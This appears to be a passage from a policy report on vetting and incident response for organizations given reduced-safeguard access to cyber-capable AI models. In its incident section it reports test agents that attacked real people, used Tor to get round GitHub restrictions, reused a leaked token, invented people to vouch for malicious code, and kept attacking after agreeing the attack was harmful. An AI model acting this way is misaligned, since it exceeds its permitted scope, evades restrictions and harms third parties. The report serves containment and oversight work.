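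A vulnerability leak needs a different response from other incidents, because cutting off access to the model doesn't make the leaked details secret again. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the maintainer time to fix it before publishing. After a leak, attackers may already have the details, so the tester needs to tell the maintainer the same day, and the maintainer may have to tell users to switch off a feature before a fix exists. A team with 200 unfixed findings in 40 projects could have 40 maintainers to contact, so it should keep an up-to-date list of those contacts, stored separately from the findings.

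### From the first alert to restored access

The usual reference for incident response in the US is NIST's SP 800-61, which NIST revised in April 2025. Revision 3 organizes the work around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. For a trusted tester, those last three functions can be divided into seven steps:

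| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The tester's monitoring staff, or the developer | Notice unusual activity and decide whether it is an incident |
| Stop the access | The tester's administrator, or the developer if nobody answers | Disable credentials, halt agents, isolate machines |
| Notify | The tester's named contact | Tell the developer and anyone affected |
| Preserve records | The tester and the developer, each for its own logs | Copy the logs and suspend automatic deletion |
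| Investigate | Security staff who weren't involved | Work out what happened, how far it spread and why |
| Repair | The tester's engineers and the owners of affected systems | Fix the cause and remove whatever the intruder or agent left behind |
| Restore | The tester asks, and the developer decides | Return access once the fix has passed a test |

A tester shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish before notifying others, because the owner of an affected system may need to act right away.

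Stopping the access can also destroy evidence. Deleting the virtual machine an agent runs on may be the quickest way to stop it, but this deletes the agent's files and whatever was in memory. Disconnecting the machine from the network and leaving it switched on stops the agent from reaching anyone and keeps the evidence. In a case of staff misuse, the tester should copy the logs before confronting the employee, who might otherwise delete them.

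### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government evaluator rather than a defender, but it has similar access to the upper tiers and can have the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations.

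In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable failure rate for either model, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

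On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The response to the alert was fast, but the behavior had begun on July 25. If the first action came a full three days before the alert, the agents had about 73 hours to act, and stopping them the moment the alert arrived would have shortened that by little more than 1%. AISI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert when it did, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and an ordinary connection might not have stood out.

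Notifying OpenAI took longer than containing the incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI told the company about the incident on August 3, six days after the alert and one day before the public announcement. AISI may have discovered the OpenAI model's part only after several days of reading transcripts. But it could have sent a short warning on the first day, when it already knew that something had gone badly wrong in a challenge it was also running on OpenAI's model.

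AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. The cleanup mattered because stopping an agent doesn't remove its accounts or credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI also searched past tests for earlier cases and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

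AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes:

- tighter controls on agents' internet access
- monitoring that watches each run live and can flag or block an action
- a review of how it designs tests, including whether agents can solve them as intended

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its evaluations. The pause had lasted about two months, and AISI described the work so far as a first phase.

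Most reviewers would have trusted AISI more than almost any other applicant. It is part of a government, has published guidelines on isolating AI agents, and already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. But it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. Even a trusted tester can therefore lack adequate controls. A developer could have found the gap by asking whether agents could reach the open internet and what would stop them from contacting a stranger.

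Developers' own tests have reached real systems too, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### Keeping agents inside a test

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that connects only to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside it.
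- Check that configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves that scope.

An agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents in other runs went beyond the scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

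Anthropic also recommends wording boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the agent may conclude that the websites it reaches are part of the simulation. An instruction still applies even if somebody has misconfigured the network.

But better wording may not be enough. In a follow-up experiment, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the agent's actions up to a point in the July incident and let it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked as often as before, sometimes after agreeing that the attack would be harmful. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted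 real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The 83% applies to replays from one point in the transcript, so the rate in a fresh test would probably be much lower. AISI's edits also gave the model a fact rather than an order to stop, and an explicit ban might have worked better. Some models stop by themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a prototype concluded that a cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise and ended its attack, but it had already broken into a real application. Testers should write clear instructions and block the connection.

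Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional company in one of its tests accidentally shared its name with a real internet domain. The model had internet access by mistake and attacked the real website. Test designers can avoid such collisions by using addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register because internet standards reserve them.

Even careful builders miss errors in test environments. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated network so far, which both models broke into in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The error affected movement within the simulated network and did not open a route to the internet.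 It occurred even though the security company SpecterOps had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review its security design. Having a model attack the sandbox before the real test therefore seems especially worthwhile, because it can find errors that a review on paper misses.

These practices cover evaluations, and a red team can't adopt all of them because its agents may have to reach a client's real systems over the internet. The closest equivalent is an allowlist that limits outbound traffic to those systems and the model's API, along with a monitor that has been given the agreed scope. In August, Anthropic was developing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

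### Turning readiness into conditions

Neither company's help pages for testers set a deadline for reporting an incident or a maximum time for cutting off access, and neither company's pages require testers to rehearse a response plan. Anthropic asks for a security contact only when an organization applies to serve customers. A 75-person red team doing internal work has to name its lead, but not a contact who can be reached at night.

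Applicants to the CVP also accept program terms, and those serving customers accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum as well. Either document could require them to report incidents, but the help page doesn't reproduce the documents or mention such a requirement. Testers can download the program terms from Anthropic's Verification Portal and should read them before an incident occurs. OpenAI's troubleshooting page explains how to report a blocked request or a lost security key, but not what to do about a stolen API key or an agent that has attacked a third party.

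Developers could make readiness an objective requirement with four conditions. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Condition | Possible standard | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact | One of two named people answers within 30 minutes, at any hour | Unannounced calls, some of them at night |
| Notification | A first report within 24 hours, or at once if the danger continues | Compare the time of the tester's alert with the time of the report |
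| Cutting off access | All credentials disabled and agents stopped within 30 minutes | A timed drill, using the last request in the developer's own log |
| Rehearsed plan | A rehearsal in the past year that covers all four kinds of incident | A dated record of what failed and what the tester changed |

The contact has to be available at night because agents run overnight. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest network. A run of that length started at 5 p.m. would end at about 8:24 the next morning, and the office might be empty for most of it.

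How quickly a tester can cut off access depends partly on the developer. OpenAI warns that turning Daybreak on or off for an API project can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and a change to a ChatGPT workspace role can take about 10. If a tester relies on that switch alone, a thief might have reduced safeguards until it takes effect, and the stolen key could still work with the ordinary model afterward. The plan should therefore include disabling the key itself and stopping the machines that run the agents.

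A drill that starts with a phone call tests everything except detection, where AISI lost most of its time. To test detection too, a developer could set up a harmless server outside the agreed scope and ask one employee of the tester to have an agent contact it without telling colleagues. The developer would record when the connection arrived and when the tester reported it, so two reviewers would calculate the same delay.

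Answering within 30 minutes at any hour is easy for a bank with a night shift but hard for a firm of four, where each person would be on call one week in four. An individual researcher can't do it at all. Small firms and individuals could instead agree in advance to let the developer freeze their access if nobody answers. They would occasionally lose a night's work to a false alarm, but nobody would have to be on call overnight.

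Testers also need a person at the developer whom they can reach at any hour, for example to disable a leaked key. OpenAI's troubleshooting page sends them to ordinary support, and neither that page nor Anthropic's gives an emergency contact.

### How soon to report

Two US state laws set deadlines for developers to report safety incidents, but neither sets one for trusted testers. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. If the same limits had applied to AISI's message to OpenAI, six days would have met California's ordinary deadline but missed New York's.

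The laws also leave out many incidents that a developer would want to hear about. SB 53's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an attempted attack that a maintainer catches would probably not count. A developer also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so a slow tester can delay the public report without anyone breaking the law.

A 24-hour reporting limit for testers seems reasonable because the first report needs to give only the time, the account, what the tester has stopped and who else may be affected. The full explanation can follow the investigation. In August, OpenAI promised to set clearer notification and escalation processes for outside evaluations, and it could extend them to Daybreak.

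The duty to report should have a threshold so that testers don't have to report trivial errors, such as an agent mistyping an address. A tester could report when an agent or employee has acted on someone else's system without permission, or when an outsider may have obtained a credential or details of an unfixed flaw. It could record blocked attempts in its own log instead.

Testers may also keep quiet if they expect a report to end their access. A developer could promise not to revoke access solely because of an honest mistake that is reported promptly, but to revoke it if a tester hides one. It could still pause access while it investigates. When AISI reported its mistakes publicly and in detail, OpenAI thanked it and promised to keep working together.

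People outside the program, such as the maintainer the agent tried to pressure, also need to be told. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government plans to develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support those affected. Until such procedures exist, the tester has to work out whom to contact and what help to offer.

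### Losing access and getting it back

Whether a tester can regain access depends on why it lost it.

| Reason for losing access | Who acts | Published way back |
|---|---|---|
| An individual Daybreak user's plan or security setup no longer qualifies | OpenAI | Fix the problem and reapply, with a new identity check if security was the cause |
| Another Daybreak eligibility or policy decision | OpenAI | Follow the instructions in the notice |
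| A CVP organization has too many users | Anthropic's software | Remove the extra users |
| A CVP workspace doesn't meet the required settings | Anthropic's software | Correct the settings |
| Activity that violates Anthropic's policies | Anthropic, at its discretion | None on the help page |

Access lost under the CVP's automatic rules is the easiest to regain, since it returns when the organization complies. Daybreak is harsher on individuals, who may not pass the new review even if they fix the problem the next day. But OpenAI notifies them which requirement they no longer meet and lets them keep their ChatGPT account and existing chats.

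Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whether a tester can reapply after a discretionary withdrawal of access, as a refused applicant can, or appeal the decision. A tester that has fixed the cause of an incident should know what evidence it needs to regain access. A developer could ask for a short account of the cause, proof of the fix and a repeat of the drill that the tester would have failed before the fix. It could then restore access in stages, as AISI did when it resumed most of its evaluations before the rest.

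Testers can also lose access through no fault of their own. Kumari reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic later restored it for some US organizations. A foreign tester could not have kept its access by improving its security. An incident plan should therefore include a way to keep working without the model, such as a second provider or staff who can do the analysis by hand.

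Suspending honest testers harms them in ways the developer doesn't see. In the previous section's example, pausing every flagged account during the review would interrupt about 11 honest testers for each attacker. Pausing is worthwhile only if an attacker would do more than about 11 times as much harm during the review as the pause does to the average honest tester. With a model that writes working exploits, that could easily be true. A faster review would reduce the harm whether or not the developer pauses access, which is a good reason to have reviewers available on weekends.

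Testers also vary widely around the average. A firm halfway through a routine test can usually wait until Monday, but a hospital's security team responding to a break-in may need the model within the hour. Anthropic could use its right to narrow access to move a flagged red team down to Defense Access during the review. The team could still analyze malware and investigate the break-in, but would face far more blocks on writing exploits. If the concern is a stolen credential, though, the developer should revoke it and give the team a new one after confirming the requester's identity by phone.

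## Should published conditions replace judgement about whom to trust?

Anthropic can refuse an applicant that meets every condition it publishes, and OpenAI publishes too few conditions for an applicant to tell whether it qualifies. Both programs end with a discretionary judgement about whether to trust the applicant. A developer could drop that step and promise access to everyone who meets a published list of conditions. This would make the program fairer and more predictable for honest applicants, but it would also guarantee access to an attacker whose documents satisfied the list.

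### The case for published conditions

The four-person testing firm may have to put a second tester through an exam. That would be a sensible investment if Anthropic promised access to every firm that met its listed conditions, but at present meeting them gives the firm only a chance of approval.

Published conditions also make favoritism harder. Developers sell other services to many of the companies that apply, and a reviewer may find it awkward to refuse a large customer. If the conditions require two certified testers and the customer has one, the reviewer can cite that as the reason for refusal. A small firm that is refused also has some basis for an appeal, because it can point to the conditions it met, whereas without published conditions it could only ask the reviewer to reconsider.

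OpenAI made much of this case itself in April 2026, when it argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and planned to automate more of the decisions over time. But in the same announcement, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI action plan from the same month, bases the company's tiers on "trust, mission need, and defensive impact" and gives priority to companies that protect thousands or millions of people. That priority seems sensible, but somebody has to estimate how many people each company protects and decide how much that number counts. OpenAI apparently saw objective criteria as a goal, and kept using judgement for the models that worried it most.

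The US government now helps choose who gets early access to some models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) makes a similar case about these choices, contrasting a governance process, which has published thresholds and time limits, with discretion, which depends on relationships and too often on politics. National security doesn't require complete secrecy. For decades, US export-control rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. An AI developer could similarly publish what it asks of applicants and keep its fraud checks private.

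### The case for judgement

Documents cannot prove an applicant's intent. If the ShinyHunters affiliate had cited those two bug bounties in an application, a reviewer who phoned the companies might have learned that the applicant had also extorted them. A published list could require such calls, but someone would still have to judge what a hesitant answer meant.

Attackers can prepare for a published list, for example by earning a CVE credit. They can also manipulate reviewers, though, which weakens this objection to publishing conditions. A confident impostor may find it easier to fool a reviewer than to falsify a record in a public registry.

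Published conditions can also fall behind the technology. De Mooy, who favors published thresholds, gives the example of lawmakers defining advanced AI models by the amount of computation used in training, as they often have. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in an earlier US federal rule and is 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. Computation is easy to measure, but a developer can stay just below the threshold or use cheap additional training to give a smaller model new abilities. A list of conditions for testers could go out of date in the same way if it was written before AI agents could attack real networks.

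However, developers can change their lists of conditions, and Anthropic and OpenAI revise theirs often. Developers need discretion mostly between noticing a new risk and publishing a condition that deals with it. For example, a developer could let itself refuse applicants on unpublished grounds for 30 days, and then either publish the new condition or admit them.

### When a rule costs less than a standard

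Legal scholars have long studied the same choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers can know the limit before they set off. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to decide in advance what is allowed. Standards tend to take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what they require and each court has to work it out again.

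Whether a detailed list of conditions or a general standard takes less time overall depends on the number of applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list takes 400 hours to write, and each application then takes the applicant and reviewer one hour combined. The standard takes 40 hours to write, but each application then takes five hours. For n applications, the list takes 400 + n hours and the standard takes 40 + 5n, so the list takes less time above 90 applications.

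| Applications | Hours with a published list | Hours with a general standard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 430 | 190 |
| 90 | 490 | 490 |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 10,040 |

On this reasoning, a list suits Defense Access, which is open to many organizations and individuals, while a standard may suit Specialized Access, which few organizations need. Frequent changes weaken the case for a list, because a developer that rewrites its list from scratch every two months needs more than 90 applications in each period to justify the work.

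Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A tester who reads that keys must expire within seven days can change the setting the same afternoon, while one who reads only that its security must be adequate may spend money on the wrong measures.

People often criticise rules for admitting some bad cases and excluding some good ones. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards, because either can be simple or complex. For example, Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers excludes a skilled one-person company because the requirement is crude, and keeping it secret would not change that. Anthropic could add a published route for such companies, though a longer list of conditions takes more work to write and read.

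The comparison with law is limited because courts apply most standards to things people have already done, whereas a developer approves a tester before the tester has done anything with the model. Judgement seems more useful when deciding whether to revoke access than when granting it, because the reviewer may by then have more evidence to consider, such as logs, an explanation from the tester and perhaps an account from an affected third party.

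### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have tested whether predictions about people are more accurate when an expert reads a file and forms an overall view, or when a mechanical method combines the facts in the same way every time, for example by adding up points. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared the two across studies of human health and behavior. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in the rest the experts came close to the mechanical method, matched it or beat it.

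This is decent evidence against the view that an experienced reviewer will usually see what a checklist misses. But it concerns how to combine information, not how to collect it. A reviewer may be the best person to phone a client and check whether a reference is genuine. The reviewer could then score the answer on a fixed scale, and the developer could use a formula to combine that score with the rest of the application.

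But malicious testers are unusually hard to predict with a formula, because a developer needs many past cases with known outcomes to choose good weights. In the earlier hypothetical example, only 10 of the 20,000 users were malicious. If the developer had caught six of them, it would have six cases to learn from, each perhaps involving a different trick. It would also never find out how the applicants it refused would have behaved.

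The usual measure of accuracy is also nearly useless when attackers are this rare, because a formula that approved everyone would be right about 99.95% of users and miss every attacker. Attackers also have a strong reason to study the conditions for access and disguise themselves to meet them, whereas patients rarely have a reason to do the same with a diagnostic formula.

The success of formulas in other fields doesn't show that a published list of conditions is a good formula. Anthropic's list may be sensible, but Anthropic publishes it without evidence that testers with a SOC 2 report misuse the model less often than testers without one.

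These problems don't show that reviewers would do better, because reviewers have the same few cases to learn from and may never hear which approvals were mistakes. The surest advantage of fixed conditions here is consistency, and developers can measure how inconsistent their reviewers are, for example by having two of them separately decide the same 100 applications. If each approved 90% at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so that much agreement would be no evidence that they were judging the same thing.

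### What the US did after the anthrax letters

The US government has used both fixed conditions and judgement to vet people who handle dangerous pathogens. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five. Congress responded by barring certain people from access to "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. NSABB, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity, described the system in its 2009 report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*.

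The law disqualifies anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive, an unlawful drug user or in the US illegally
- has a dishonorable discharge from the military
- has been in a mental institution by formal commitment, or has a formal ruling of mental incapacity
- is a national of a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless lawfully a permanent US resident

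Most of these are facts that two reviewers could look up and agree on. But even this fixed list depends partly on judgement, because the law also excludes anyone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power.

Applicants gave fingerprints, and officials searched federal databases for disqualifying facts. Approval lasted five years, but the FBI received an automatic notice if an approved person was arrested. It had also recently begun rechecking names about every six months. People could appeal a denial. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed. NSABB suggests that laboratories had already screened out unsuitable people, or that the check had deterred them from applying. It is unclear from the failure rate whether the check stopped anyone dangerous.

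The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked with anthrax, had sent the letters alone. According to CBS News, Ivins died in 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no jury considered the evidence. The Army told CBS News that it granted his security clearance in September 2004, almost three years after the letters, so his case doesn't quite show that a clearance can fail, as is sometimes claimed. However, the military had run its own background checks on the laboratory's workers since at least 2001.

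A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists later reviewed Ivins's medical records with a federal court's permission. It concluded that his decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reports. The panel found that the information was in his medical record and accessible to personnel "had it been pursued", as quoted by Good Morning America. Treatment that never led to a formal commitment wasn't on the fixed list, so someone would have had to look for it and judge what it meant.

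This is probably the best single case for discretion. But the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed, and many people with similar medical histories never hurt anyone. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. A closer look at Ivins might have raised an alarm without giving reviewers a reliable way to recognize the next attacker.

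Two groups of government advisers disagreed about how much judgement to add. In May 2009, NSABB considered psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks and security clearances. It found little evidence that they would identify an insider threat, and no objective way to judge someone's reliability from the results. It advised against a national program of such checks, partly because they might drive good scientists out of the field. It had more confidence in laboratory leaders who know their staff.

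Eighteen months later, the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) called for suitability assessments for people who work with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Its definition of suitability includes loyalty, honesty and sound judgement, which are hard to check. NSABB had called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for this purpose, because a graduate student's finances differ so much from a professor's. The later panel wanted laboratories to use credit checks if the law allowed, but to consider whether people pay their bills, not how much they owe. If two expert groups disagree about what a credit report shows, individual reviewers probably will too.

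The later panel also found that the FBI unit that checked applicants lacked the authority to search the mental health records in a federal database, so it couldn't reliably confirm one of the disqualifying facts on the fixed list. Better access to records would have improved the system without adding any discretion.

In the Federal Register (2012), the government created Tier 1 and required laboratories to assess people before giving them access to Tier 1 agents and to monitor them afterwards. The fixed list still applied to everyone.

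| | All select agents | Extra for Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | The list of disqualifying facts | The laboratory's view of the person's suitability |
| Who checks | The federal government | The laboratory |
| After approval | Database checks and notices of arrest | Monitoring, with reports from the person and colleagues |
| Way to object | Appeal | Appeal procedures at the laboratory |

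The appeal procedures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, which also recommends protecting people who report a colleague and letting staff opt out of Tier 1 work. Suitability assessments may have prevented an attack, but the guidance gives no figures on how many threats they have found.

Developers could copy this division of labor. An employer sees its red team every day, so it can notice more easily than Anthropic that someone has become erratic. Anthropic already asks employers to attest to background checks. It could also ask the organizations with the most permissive access how employees report concerns about colleagues and who acts on them.

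### The government's part in choosing testers

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives federal agencies a role in deciding who gets early access. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in a classified government assessment. Developers can let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners.

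The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory license for releasing AI models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a security company that isn't chosen can't use the order to demand a place or an explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners and points out that the order also doesn't define a covered model.

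A White House official said the government had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The next day, De Mooy reported that the White House planned to keep it secret. About 100 organizations had access at the time, with no published eligibility criteria. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups never to have the standing to negotiate a place.

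The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the criteria were still not public on October 9. It proposes that NIST publish criteria based on an organization's function, in consultation with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Function is a reasonable place to start, because a company that runs a water system needs to find flaws in it. But function shows only that the company needs a model, so the criteria should also cover how well the company would protect its access.

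The government also reviews each organization for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier jointly with the company. An organization that is refused might not know which of the two objected, or whether better security would change the decision.

### The June directive

On June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including those who work at Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

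According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration, which it argued had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. The government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government made a good decision.

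To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to DW, Mythos 5 was mostly limited to vetted organizations. Trusted testers therefore lost access to a restricted model because of a reported problem with a public one. The shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count.

Anthropic's identity checks would have done little to separate US citizens from everyone else. Individual applicants can prove their identity with a driver's license, which usually doesn't show citizenship, and Anthropic doesn't check the ID of every employee an organization adds. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Recording testers' nationality would let a developer keep some of them working during another such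 order, but it would also add to the sensitive data they have to hand over and could make it easier to exclude colleagues from abroad.

Defenders quickly objected to the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 security and technology executives asked the administration to lift it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a broad restriction could split up security teams, slow down patching and push people toward less visible workarounds. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected companies to spend their time "competing for political favors", which is the favoritism argument applied to a government instead of a reviewer.

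In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. That demand is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't give its own testers quite the same protection when it withdraws their access.

### Secure enough and still refused

Even excellent security on a tester's part may not affect decisions like these. Each of the four hypothetical organizations below meets every security condition the developer sets.

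| Organization | What blocks it | Would better security help? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank whose red team includes a Canadian, June 12 | The directive bars the Canadian, and Anthropic then disables the models for the whole team | No |
| German software company, after the export controls end | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval | No |
| British testing firm, September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations | No |
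| Hospital in a region OpenAI doesn't support | OpenAI can't approve its account for Daybreak | No |

The British example is based on a letter to Parliament from Henry de Zoete, the director of the UK AI Security Institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites de Zoete as saying that Anthropic made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organization outside the US had access. That excluded the institute, even though it had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro's article appeared.

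These limits have since loosened at least partly. The institute has tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and Anthropic has put Mythos models in all three CVP tiers. Anthropic doesn't list nationality among the proofs and security controls for those tiers. But it wasn't a published condition on June 12 either, so a foreign tester can't infer much from its absence.

Publishing a condition doesn't make it fair or relevant. A nationality requirement, for example, is objective, since two reviewers looking at the same passport would agree on whether the tester met it. If the government published that requirement, foreign testers would know they were excluded but would still have no way to qualify.

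There are some good reasons to consider nationality. A foreign government may be able to pressure its citizens or seize a company's computers, and the US can't easily prosecute a tester who is abroad. Criminal records in other countries are also harder to check. In its 2010 recommendations, the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel suggested asking foreign scientists to bring a background check from their home country, or having US officials there look into one.

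The select agent rules address these worries more narrowly than the June directive did. They bar nationals of a few countries but exempt permanent residents. NSABB urged the government to keep welcoming foreign researchers while checking them as rigorously as Americans. A Canadian scientist could get approval under the select agent rules to work with Ebola virus in a US laboratory, but the directive barred the same scientist from using Fable 5, which had been publicly available for three days.

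A nationality rule for testers could follow the same pattern, with a list of countries, an exemption for permanent residents and an extra check for everyone else. It would let the government respond to a specific threat without shutting out most foreign defenders.

### Three ways to combine conditions and judgement

Few people argue for a program without any judgement, so the practical question is where to use it. A developer could treat its published conditions as a minimum that applicants must meet before a reviewer considers them. It could instead admit any applicant who meets the conditions unless it has specific evidence against that applicant. Or it could let reviewers use their judgement, but require them to rely only on published grounds, give written reasons and allow appeals.

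| Applicant that meets every condition | Minimum before judgement | Presumption of access | Stated reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known bank | Very likely gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Unknown four-person firm | Depends on the reviewer | Gets in | Gets in unless a published ground applies |
| Attacker's front company with a genuine credential | A reviewer may catch it | Gets in unless the developer has evidence | A reviewer can refuse over unclear ownership, then has to defend the decision |
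| Foreign firm excluded by government policy | Refused, perhaps without knowing why | Refused, because the law overrides the presumption | Refused, but learns that policy was the reason |

The CVP mostly works in the first way, as do the rules for Tier 1 pathogens. Reviewers spend no time on applicants who fail the basic conditions, and they get a last chance to catch a front company. But only applicants who fall short can predict the outcome. Favoritism can also survive in the second step, where nobody has to explain why one qualified firm got in and another didn't.

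A presumption of access gives small firms the most certainty. Whether it is safe depends on how many attackers would meet the conditions and how much harm each could do. If a share p of qualifying applicants is malicious, approving them all does more good than harm if each attacker does less than (1 − p)/p times as much harm as an honest tester does good. That limit is about 2,000 times if p is 0.05% and 99 times if p is 1%. An attacker with a model that writes working exploits could plausibly exceed the limit of 99, and perhaps the limit of 2,000.

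A presumption is therefore reasonable for Defense Access, where the classifiers still stop most attacks, but risky for tiers with few blocks. It also makes weak conditions more dangerous, because no reviewer would make up for them. Anthropic would have to close the gap for new companies with a single CVE credit before promising access to everyone on its list.

Stated reasons for refusal and a right to appeal seem better suited to Red Team Access. The published grounds might include a false statement in the application, a connection to a banned user, ownership that the developer can't confirm, an unresolved security incident and a legal restriction. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a ground applied, but they couldn't refuse a firm for being small or unfamiliar.

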